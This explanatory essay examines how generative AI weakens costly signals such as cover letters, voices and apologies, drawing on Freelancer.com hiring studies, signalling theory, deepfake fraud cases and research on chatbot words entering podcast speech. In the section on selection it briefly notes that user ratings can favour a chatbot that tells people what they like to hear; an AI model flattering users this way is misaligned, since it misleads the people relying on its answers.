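# How AI changes human culture and weakens trust in public signals and institutions

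## What culture, signals and trust in institutions are

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, now supplies part of what people read, hear and watch, and it influences how they write and speak. People also judge strangers, news and organisations by such material, such as a careful letter, a familiar voice, a video or a published paper. Some researchers argue that easily made AI versions will leave people with less reliable evidence about one another and weaken the institutions that depend on it.

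An employer with one job to fill receives two application letters. Both are free of mistakes, mention the firm's latest project, and explain clearly why the applicant's experience fits. A few years ago, the employer could have concluded that both applicants had put in effort. Now one may have spent an evening on the letter and the other ten seconds, and the employer can't tell which. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, Wharton School economist Judd Kessler explains that these letters used to help employers judge applicants because strong candidates found it easier to write a good one, and only candidates who wanted the job would spend hours tailoring it.

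In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large online labour market, gave some of its paying members a button that writes a cover letter for a given job post. Employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined about five million letters from that year. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%.

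### Culture, signals and institutions

Culture is the language, beliefs, practices, values and works that people learn from one another. For example, most people learned whether to close a letter with "Kind regards" or "Yours faithfully" from letters they received. Each closing is a cultural variant, one version of something that people can learn and pass on. Culture in this sense includes conspiracy theories as well as poems, since the word implies no praise.

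Researchers who study cultural change use the term "culture" about as broadly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts any socially learned information as culture, from skills and norms to the rules of institutions. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that one individual acquires from another. It is less clear how this applies when a student picks up a turn of phrase from a chatbot, which learned from human text. The paper covers such cases with the term "machine culture", meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. Under either definition, the phrase is part of human culture once the student's friends start to copy it.

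A signal is something observable from which people infer something they cannot observe. For example, people passing a bakery cannot taste the bread, but they can see how many others are willing to queue for it. Signalling theory, the branch of social science that studies these inferences, usually deals with a narrower situation. *Signals of Trustworthiness in Social Exchange* (Przepiorka, Gambetta and Berger, 2016) describes a sender who tries to persuade a receiver of something the receiver cannot observe. An application letter fits this description, but the bakery queue does not, because the people in it are not trying to persuade anyone. The letter also used to be a costly signal, one that is informative because it takes more time, effort or money to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates.

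An institution is a lasting organisation or practice with roles and rules on which others rely. In a school, for example, teachers teach, examiners mark, and employers who have never visited rely on the grades. *What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2007) defines institutions more broadly, as systems of established social rules that structure how people interact, including many with no staff or address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* focuses on organisations and systems of organisations, made up of roles with tasks and rules for performing them. Courts, journals and public consultations fit both definitions.

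The same entry distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. Judges make up a supreme court, but the court lasts only while citizens accept its authority. The entry also describes an institution's informal side, the attitudes and habits that pervade it but aren't in its rules. A journal could keep every written rule of peer review and still decline if its referees stopped reading closely.

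### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is willingness to rely on a person, source or institution. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A patient who takes the pills a pharmacist gives him trusts that pharmacist. She is trustworthy if she knows the drugs and checks the dose even when she is busy and nobody is watching. Both trust and trustworthiness are usually limited to particular matters, so the patient can trust the pharmacist with pills but not with the brakes of a car.

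Most philosophers think trust involves more than willingness to rely on something. People rely on alarm clocks, but a broken clock can only disappoint them, while a friend can betray them. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires, with goodwill and moral commitment as two candidates. For strangers, recordings and government agencies, it is mostly enough to treat trust as willingness to rely, because the practical question is whether people rely on the right ones.

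People often misplace both their trust and their distrust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each. Investors, many of them professionals, placed billions with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents in Germany and the United Kingdom refused the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

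Opinion polls cannot detect either error. O'Neill cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures measure respondents' attitudes, not how often doctors or journalists tell the truth, which is what a patient or a newspaper reader needs to know. A fall in trust is also not a loss in itself. If a newspaper starts to print invented interviews, its readers should trust it less, and it would be worrying if they didn't.

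Trust can easily fail to match trustworthiness because people can seldom observe trustworthiness directly. In daily life, they can judge others by repeated dealings. O'Neill points out that in a large society they must judge people they have never met, institutions they cannot see into and expertise they do not share, while anyone untrustworthy has good reason to hide it. So they rely on indirect evidence, or signals.

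A person can reasonably rely on such evidence and still be deceived. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a fraud that the Hong Kong police described in early 2024. An employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and afterwards authorised large transfers. The fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the person or thing trusted is trustworthy. The employee's trust was not well-grounded, but it was arguably justified, since seeing and hearing colleagues had always been decent evidence of their presence.

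When a whole society makes the two errors, Ferrara calls them credulity (believing convincing fabrications) and cynicism (believing nothing, even true evidence). According to *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a research review, doubts about AI-made content can spread to unrelated human-written material. Some people benefit from this distrust. For example, a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

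### False content, lost information and changed culture

False content, the loss of information in signals, and change in culture can each occur without the others, though people tend to confuse them in public discussion of AI. A fact-checker, for instance, can help only with false content.

False content misrepresents the world. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, opens with an example. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated calls in an AI-made imitation of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them to "save their vote" for November. The calls misrepresented both who was speaking and how voting works, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. Whether content is false is a separate question from whether AI made it, because AI can produce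 accurate content and people can write lies. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns that a visible "AI-generated" label encourages readers to judge whether a text is true by its origin.

A signal can become uninformative even when its content stays true. Suppose half of all applicants for a job are conscientious, and 80% of them send a carefully tailored letter, compared with 20% of the other applicants. An employer who receives a tailored letter should then raise the probability that its writer is conscientious from 50% to 80%. If everyone gets a letter-writing tool and 90% of both groups send tailored letters, the probability after reading one stays at 50%. The letters may be accurate and better written than before, but they no longer help the employer identify conscientious applicants because both groups are equally likely to send them.

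Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation that verifies each participant's identity. If most participants have an AI system draft their comments, officials can no longer take a fluent, well-argued comment as a sign of effort, knowledge or strong feeling, even though none of the comments are fraudulent.

A culture changes when people change what they say, make, believe or do. For example, job applicants who read enough machine-written letters may start to write that way without AI's help, and regional idioms and dry jokes may disappear from application letters. This could happen even if every letter were truthful and employers could still find good workers by other means.

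AI can also change culture for the better. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional play in the board game Go barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's ideas and began making moves that neither earlier players nor the program had made.

### Direct and diffuse harm

A caller clones a young woman's voice from clips she has posted online and uses it to phone her father, say there has been an accident and ask for money. He sends it. This is direct harm, which means that one can trace it from a particular act or system to an identifiable victim. The father knows when he lost the money and how much, and the police know what crime to investigate even if they never find the caller.

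Diffuse harm is damage to a shared condition that accumulates from many acts, each of which may be harmless or lawful. Voice cloning could cause such harm if it became common. Actors could license copies of their voices for audiobooks, companies use them on help lines, teenagers use them for jokes, and a small number of criminals use them for fraud. After some years, nobody could safely identify a caller by voice, even though most people who used cloned voices had done nothing wrong. Banks would add another check, and a father who got a call from his daughter asking for help would hang up and call her back. A daughter who really had been in an accident would lose several minutes convincing her family of her identity.

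Ferrara lists a voice match among the proofs that were once hard to fake but are now easy to fake, and uses "epistemic tax" to mean the extra work of establishing who said what. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that the damage to shared knowledge comes from all uses of AI together, and that no single use fundamentally undermines it.

Neither direct nor diffuse harm is inherently more serious. One fraud can ruin a family, while a little extra checking on each call is a nuisance that becomes a serious burden only when millions of people have to do it. A single act can also cause both kinds of harm, as when a fraud robs one father and news of it makes another doubt a genuine call. The Freelancer.com data contain a mild example of diffuse harm. The link between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer weakened, whether or not the letter was written with the platform's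 button. Applicants who still wrote each letter by hand had less to gain from the work, and could not have named anyone who had wronged them.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI will make information less reliable and institutions weaker has five premises:

1. AI systems make or shape a growing part of culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes this as a shift from amplifying human culture to generating it.
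2. Some of the signals on which people rely become less informative as a result.
3. People adjust their trust in response, and often adjust it badly, so that they rely on what they should doubt or doubt what they should rely on.
4. Institutions that depend on those signals work worse.
5. The process is hard to see and hard to govern.

Each premise can be true or false separately. For example, the first would hold and the second would not if AI systems wrote most of the world's song lyrics without affecting what anyone can infer from a voice or a letter. If only the fifth failed, the damage would be real, but governments and institutions could find it and act on it. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

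The evidence from Freelancer.com supports the second premise but not the fourth. The letters became less informative, and employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform. The correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. That looks like a sensible adjustment of trust, although Cui and colleagues note that it may favour established workers over newcomers. On the fourth premise, they found no evidence of a change in overall interviewing, hiring, job completion or wages, but they call this result preliminary because it may miss long-term effects. They could study these questions because the platform had recorded every click on the button. In most hiring nobody keeps such a record, and neither the employer nor a researcher can tell which letters a machine wrote.

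## How costly signals work and what happens when AI makes them cheap

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence proposed a reason why people work for qualifications they may never use. A bank doesn't need medieval history, but it may still prefer a history graduate if people who finish a degree easily also tend to make good bankers. The explanation assumes that people only do what they expect to benefit from overall. As Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* (2025), anyone who sees a person take a costly step can then infer that the benefit exceeds the cost for that person.

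Biologists explain some animal behaviour the same way. A gazelle that leaps high in front of wild dogs uses energy it may need to escape. A fast gazelle can spare that energy more easily than a slow one, and the dogs are more likely to chase gazelles that leap less.

### Spence's model applied to a cover letter

Suppose a tailored letter costs an able applicant $10 in time and effort. A less able applicant has to look up half the terms in the job post, so the same letter costs him $40. Each gains $25 if the employer believes he is able. The able applicant gains $15 overall by writing the letter. The less able one would lose $15, so he doesn't write one. The employer can correctly conclude that anyone who sent a tailored letter is able, even though she never saw anyone write.

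This works only because the employer's good opinion is worth $25, which lies between the two applicants' costs. If it were worth $50, both would write, and if it were worth $5, neither would. The costs also have to differ. If a letter cost each applicant $20, both would write one, and the employer couldn't use the letters to tell them apart.

Now an AI system cuts the cost of a letter to $1 for both kinds of applicant, so both write one. If 30% of the applicants are able, 30% of the letters come from able applicants, and an employer learns nothing about the sender's ability from reading one.

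Applicants keep sending letters even when nobody learns anything from them, because an applicant who stops alone loses more than he saves. Suppose an applicant's gain is proportional to how likely the employer thinks he is to be able, so that a 30% chance is worth $7.50 to him. If the employer assumes that anyone who sends no letter is less able, an applicant who skips it saves $1 and loses $7.50. The letter has become a requirement, and sending one gives an applicant no advantage over the others who do.

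Able applicants' net gain falls from $15 to $6.50, while less able applicants' net gain rises from nothing to the same $6.50. The total cost of the letters from a hundred applicants falls from $300 to $100, so applicants as a group are better off, but the employer no longer knows whom to hire.

AI may also cut costs without making them equal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that if it halves both costs, a letter can still distinguish the two groups, but only when applicants have less to gain. In the example, the costs would fall to $5 and $20. Both applicants would now write to gain $25, but only the able one would write to gain $15. A partial fall in costs therefore destroys a signal first where people have the most to gain from sending it.

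A letter can also show how much an applicant wants the job. Suppose a letter costs every applicant $20 to write, and an interview is worth $25 to someone who hopes to stay for years but $5 to someone who is applying everywhere. Only the first applicant will write one. If the cost falls to $1, both will, and the letter no longer shows who wants the job more.

### Proofs about the mind

People cannot see each other's ability or keenness. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies a hidden fact about the performer's mind, such as an intention, a value or a piece of knowledge. People need such proofs when they could gain by lying and neither reputation nor punishment keeps them honest. For example, a stranger who wants to rent a room needs more than his word to convince the landlady that he is quiet, because a noisy man would say the same.

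Costly signalling is one of the two mechanisms that Wojtowicz and DeDeo identify. Mental effort works well as a costly signal because each person has only one brain, and an hour of attention given to one person cannot go to another.

The other mechanism, proof of knowledge, comes from cryptography. In a good test of knowledge, people who have the knowledge can always pass and people who lack it almost never can. For example, a Finn can test a woman's claim to speak Finnish by talking with her about whatever comes up. The test doesn't depend on effort, since a native speaker would pass with almost none. AI undermines such a test when it lets people pass without the knowledge, as it easily could if the conversation took place by email.

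Many everyday proofs combine the two mechanisms. Suppose a man forgot his sister's graduation. A good apology is a proof of knowledge because, to describe what he did and how it hurt her, he has to know that she saved him a seat and spent the ceremony looking at it. The time he spends on the apology is also a costly signal that he cares about her. The apology fails if he gets the offence wrong or if he obviously dashed it off.

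In experiments by Glikson and Asscher, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, people found an apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI. They did not mind if the writer had used it only to correct spelling or grammar.

### What writing does besides giving evidence

In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs online and found that their signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that copies a signature from a template. The publisher offered refunds and Dylan apologised, although the machine's copies may have looked more like his usual handwriting than a hurried scribble would have.

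Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use this case to introduce decoupling, which means producing a text or other work without the human activity that once gave it part of its value. They distinguish three functions of that activity:

- **Evidence.** Writing can reveal something about the writer, such as an applicant's interest in a job. Spence's model deals with this function.
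- **Formation.** Writing can change the writer. Teachers set essays partly because students learn by struggling with an argument, and a judge who must give written reasons may think harder about the case.
- **Constitution.** The activity can be part of what the thing is. A Dylan autograph is something Dylan signed, and a will is valid only if someone made it by the procedure the law prescribes.

One text can serve all three functions. The brother's apology to his sister is evidence that he cares, writing it may make him understand what he did, and some people would say it only counts as an apology if he chose the words himself.

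The losses fall on different people at different times. Readers lose evidence almost at once, even when a writer didn't use AI, because they cannot rule out that the writer did. The loss of formation falls mostly on beginners and may take years to show. A constitutive loss can stay hidden until someone learns how the thing was made, as Dylan's fans did. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour add that it can also fall on the person the machine replaces. An AI system might predict exactly what a citizen would have written to a public consultation, but she would still have had no part in the consultation.

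None of this matters for a text that people value only for its content, such as a washing machine manual. It does matter for a cover letter if employers used the letter as evidence about the applicant, and researchers can test whether they did.

### What employers on Freelancer.com paid for

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested it on Freelancer.com, the labour market that introduced a letter-writing button in April 2023. The study covered about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Each application had a short letter and a bid, the price the worker asked. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers on the site receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the bid is valuable to them.

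To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade letters on nine criteria. Five, which counted double, covered fit with the job post, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Workers who had pasted in an old letter almost unchanged got no points for fit. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

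Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a cover letter clearly better tailored than most (one standard deviation above average) helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

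Workers took a minute and a half on average to read the post and write the letter. So a signal can work even if it takes little effort, as long as enough unsuitable applicants won't bother to send it.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage in tailoring was worth only $15 and no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted this, but employers couldn't see how long each one had taken. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

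The letters' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they had less reason to care about the difference.

Other things also changed over the period being compared. The number of applications per job, for instance, more than doubled. But the timing points to AI, because the link between tailoring and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further after the platform launched its own tool.

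### A simulated market without letters

The data cannot show how good the hired workers were, or what would have happened if AI had changed only the letters. To estimate both, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters. Employers in the simulated market see only bids and facts such as a worker's country and reputation on the platform.

Without letters, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Price counts for more, and more able workers find it hard to compete on price because they tend to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile (though the correlation is weak, at 0.19). Workers who are both very able and expensive lose most, and their chance of getting a job falls by 24%.

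Galdin and Silbert's main results divide as follows:

| Result | With informative letters | Afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid cut that helps as much as a clearly better-tailored letter | $26 | $15 | Observed hiring |
| Bid cut that helps as much as a clearly better reputation | $28 | $46 | Observed hiring |
| Better-tailored letters predict five-star work | Yes | No | Observed ratings |
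| Hiring of the most able fifth | Baseline | 19% lower | Simulated |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Baseline | 14% higher | Simulated |
| Average winning bid | $108 | $103 | Simulated |
| Total surplus of workers and employers | Baseline | 1% lower | Simulated |

The 19% is a simulated estimate of what could happen if letters lost all their value and nothing replaced them. Real employers still gave letters some weight in 2024, and nobody has counted the able workers who lost jobs because letters became less useful. The estimate also depends on how the researchers define ability. They had no direct measure of it, so they inferred it from workers' bids and the time they spent on applications, assuming that abler workers find it easier to put effort into a letter.

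### Other evidence from hiring

Cui and colleagues studied the same platform but measured tailoring more simply, by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. In their September 2025 version, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, almost the same as the later figure of 52%. Employers' shift to workers' records looked smaller in that version, at 5% for past review scores compared with the later 22% for reputation scores.

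Only some membership plans included the AI tool, which made it possible to compare workers who had it with workers who didn't. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and the workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, as expected if AI mainly reduces the effort for people who used to find the letter hard to write.

Employers could not tell which letters came from the tool, so they gave less weight to all of them. Employers who had recently hired for similar work reacted more strongly than newcomers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

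Effort still had some value to applicants. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual editing the AI's draft, the chance of an offer rose by about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted letters. Employers may have noticed something in the edited letters that a keyword count misses.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* is about short online jobs. *Labor market signals* (2026), which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants did not get more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more. A human-written letter can therefore become more valuable when AI letters are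 common, but only if recruiters can tell that a person wrote it.

### When AI makes a signal more informative

In the worked example, AI helps the less able applicant more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows mathematically that AI can also make ability easier to judge, if it helps the more able person more. Suppose an expert's business pitch deserves a mark of 6 and a novice's a 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's pitch and three to the novice's, both get 7 and an investor can't tell them apart. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the novice's, the marks are 9 and 5, and the expert stands out more than before.

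They tested this in 2023 by having 343 people write job applications or business pitches and 801 people with hiring or investing experience judge them. Each writer wrote pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The judges knew which ones were written with ChatGPT and had to estimate whether the writer had real experience in the field.

On average, ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4 to 9%, but it reduced them when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language. Among these writers, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, possibly because a teacher with shaky English, unlike a novice, still knows the technical terms of education and can spot a bad suggestion.

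The average effect looks small beside the 52% fall on Freelancer.com, but it measures mistakes about people's experience, whereas the 52% figure measures how much less closely employers' choices follow a feature of the letter. The judges also had the advantage of knowing who had used AI, which employers seldom know.

### Readers who suspect nothing

In Spence's model, the employer knows that letters now take little effort to write and adjusts her beliefs. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within months, but most people don't seem to do the same when they read messages from friends or strangers.

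Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all of the emails, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written the message alone and another that Alex had used AI for all of it. A third group learned only that either was possible, and a fourth heard nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

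On a standardised scale, participants rated Alex 0.39 when they knew Alex had written the email and –0.94 when they knew Alex had used AI, a very large difference. Participants who heard nothing about AI rated Alex 0.43, about the same as those who knew Alex had written it. Yet 46% of all participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

People who were directly reminded that AI was a possibility were only mildly suspicious. They gave Alex 0.13. If they averaged the scores for the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they thought each was, they put the chance of AI at about 19%. The same calculation gives only 14% for the cover letter.

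Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment seven months later had the same result. In it, 654 people read text-message apologies, a dating profile or a social media post about an internship. Participants who knew that AI had written the text thought the sender had made less effort and that the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately, and these two judgements accounted for the whole penalty. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's.

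Both experiments used made-up messages, and the participants had nothing at stake. An employer who loses money on a bad hire has more reason to be suspicious than someone paid a dollar to read a made-up email. This may explain why the Freelancer.com results look so different.

Until readers become suspicious, a signal that AI has made easy to produce still earns the full reward. In the worked example, a less able applicant who secretly uses AI gains $25 for $1, while one who admits using it may get nothing. Molnar similarly writes in *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* that secret users benefit with almost no risk, while people who are open about using AI damage their reputations. During this time, readers' trust is misplaced, although nothing seems to them to have changed.

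### Whether the old signals were worth keeping

Some people will not miss the cover letter. It took time that applicants could have spent on something useful, and it seems to favour fluent writers, whether or not the job requires writing well.

The complaint about fluency has some support. Cowgill and colleagues found that AI made it easier to recognise experts from non-English-speaking countries, so language must previously have hidden some of their expertise. But employers on Freelancer.com had not been rewarding good English before ChatGPT. Marks for language, tone, skills and experience together had no clear effect on whom they hired, while marks for fit with the job had a strong effect. A worker with awkward grammar could do well by showing that she understood the task.

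The complaint about waste is stronger. In the worked example, applicants as a group saved $200 when the letter became useless. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, total surplus, which is what workers and employers gain from the market after their costs, falls by only 1% when letters disappear. Employers get less able workers but pay about 5% less, so their surplus barely changes. Workers lose 4% of their surplus, mainly through lower pay, though they save the time they used to spend on letters.

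A signal can therefore collapse without making a market much less efficient. Able workers still lose many of the jobs they would have won, mostly to less able workers who charge less, but the sum of everyone's gains barely changes. Whether this is a serious harm depends on how much one cares that jobs go to the people who do them best.

The 1% also comes from a market where jobs had budgets of $30 to $250. An employer who picks the wrong person to fix a website can hire another next week, but a hospital that picks the wrong surgeon cannot correct the mistake as easily. The model also treats workers' abilities as fixed. If ability brings fewer jobs, some workers may put less effort into building it, and the loss would grow over time.

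Other evidence can also replace a letter. The judges in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments asked more often for costlier information, such as background checks, when writers had used ChatGPT. On Freelancer.com, the value of a good reputation to applicants rose from $28 to $46. Reputation predicts whether a worker will finish the job well, but together with the other facts visible to employers, it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the kind of ability that letters used to reveal. Even if a substitute restores the evidence, people may lose the practice they got from writing.

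These substitutes favour people who already have a record or know someone. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the loss of mental proof to hurt people outside trusted networks and formal institutions most, because they have the fewest other ways to show what they are like. By 2024, about a fifth of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never had a job on the platform. Before ChatGPT, such a worker could spend two minutes on a careful letter and show an employer that she had read the job post. A good review can't replace that letter for her, because she has to get a job before she can be reviewed.

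## How AI systems take part in cultural change

The premise that AI makes or shapes a growing part of culture covers both the material that machines produce and what people learn from it, such as when applicants pick up the style of machine-written letters.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Researchers who study cultural evolution explain cultural change by variation, transmission and selection. Variation is when some cooks finish lentil soup with lemon and others with vinegar. Transmission is when children learn the recipe from whichever parent makes the soup, perhaps with a mistake or two. Selection occurs if guests keep asking for the lemon version and more cooks start making it that way. Chance also plays a part. The vinegar version may disappear only because the last cook who made it never taught anyone.

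A large shift in any of these processes can change a culture quickly. Brinkmann and colleagues give examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder arrived from China (variation), printing presses spread texts faster (transmission), and artists and scholars took a new interest in Classical ideals (selection). They argue that AI will have a large influence because it affects all three.

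AI systems add variation partly by recombining what people have made. When users asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, it merged the two convincingly. Systems that learn by trial and error can move further from human examples. In its second game against the Go player Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies people already knew and found better ones. Language models first learn to reproduce human text, so they start out closer to DALL·E.

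A chatbot transmits culture like a book that answers questions. It can explain an idea again in simpler words, and people have used chatbots to help revive endangered languages. But chatbots also pass on biases, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. They work poorly for languages and communities with little written text, so a writer who uses one to correct text in her dialect may lose the expressions that make the dialect distinct.

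Machines were selecting what people see before chatbots existed. A streaming service may suggest a book or film because people with similar tastes liked it, and a social network suggests whom to follow. On Twitter (now X), such suggestions mostly benefited accounts that were already popular. Writers and musicians notice what the ranking programs promote and make more of it. People also select among chatbots, both by choosing which to use and by rating answers that companies then use for training. This can favour a chatbot that tells people what they like to hear.

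Brinkmann and colleagues describe many of AI's possible effects on culture as tentative conjectures, including the idea that machines will find solutions no group of people could have conceived. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of ranking programs on cultural diversity as an open question.

### Large models compared with print and markets

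*Machine culture* treats AI systems as contributors to culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats large models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated. In this view, an applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

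"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" compares large models with print, but also with markets and bureaucracies, which condense information as well as spread it. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will buy less, without having to know whether the cause was a drought or a closed port. The price is useful because it leaves out such details, but it can also leave out information that matters. The price of petrol, for example, doesn't include the damage from carbon emissions unless a government taxes them. A large model also loses some information when it condenses text. It tends to be most accurate about what was common in its training data and least accurate about what was rare.

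The history of printing gives some idea of what to expect from AI. Printing helped spread the ideas of the Enlightenment, but it also spread falsehoods. Editors, peer review and libel law reduced the harm only after long efforts by people inside and outside the trade.

The comparison fits some AI systems better than others. AlphaGo Zero did not pass on anything people had accumulated, since it was trained without human games. Farrell and colleagues wrote about the models of early 2025 and explicitly set aside future systems that act more like agents. A year later, Han and colleagues already treat people's delegation of decisions to AI as a research subject in its own right.

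*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. AI acted as a mirror when a language model trained on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic predicted the arguments that Republicans and Democrats later made about vaccine mandates. The paper argues that such forecasts will become less reliable because similar models now take part in the debates that researchers want to predict.

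### Chatbot words in human speech

An email may contain words that ChatGPT uses unusually often because the sender pasted them in. Speakers can't paste words into unscripted conversation, so those who use them there have probably learned them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this learning in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their study covers 737,083 hours of English conversation from 824,634 episodes.

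To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers first asked OpenAI's models to polish texts that people had written, such as scientific abstracts, and compared the wording before and after. "Delve" ranked highest. When GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. To exclude scripted shows, the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained a program to recognise spontaneous talk, using ratings from people who had listened for hesitations, corrections and fillers.

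The researchers used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because words like "delve" might have become more common anyway. For each word, they took other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and found a weighted average of them that had followed almost the same path over the six years before the release. They left out close synonyms, since people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less often. The later path of this average shows how often people would probably have said "delve" without ChatGPT. If the expected number of episodes containing the word is 100 and the actual number is 144, the word is 44% above its expected level.

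Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose by 44% in the period 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. To check this result, the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, and none departed as sharply from its predicted frequency. "Delve" also rose by about 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but it rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts of all kinds and fell by 7% in sports podcasts.

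Use of "delve" was furthest above its expected level around the middle of 2024, and then it fell. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, the word was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then it had become known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. When GPT-5 edited scientific abstracts, it used the word less often than the human authors had. Some speakers may have avoided the word on purpose, while others may have come across it less.

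"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their expected levels. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common after its release and 8 became less common, though for more than half of the 36 the change was so uncertain that it is weak evidence on its own. The timing supports a link with ChatGPT, because the same group of words showed almost no change on average when the researchers moved the assumed release date to each of 28 earlier months.

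Still, the podcasts do not show how any particular speaker picked up a word. A host could have learned "meticulous" from a chatbot, from an article a chatbot wrote, or from a guest who used it first. The speakers also talk to a public audience, which most people don't.

### Learning words from a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues tested the most direct route in an experiment with 496 people. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures, guessed which one a chatbot was describing, and then described the picture aloud. The researchers told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup" and "fix" or "repair", and randomly chose the set of words for each participant.

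Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures for a future player, this time without the chatbot. They used a given word in 58% of cases if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym. When asked at the end which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choice.

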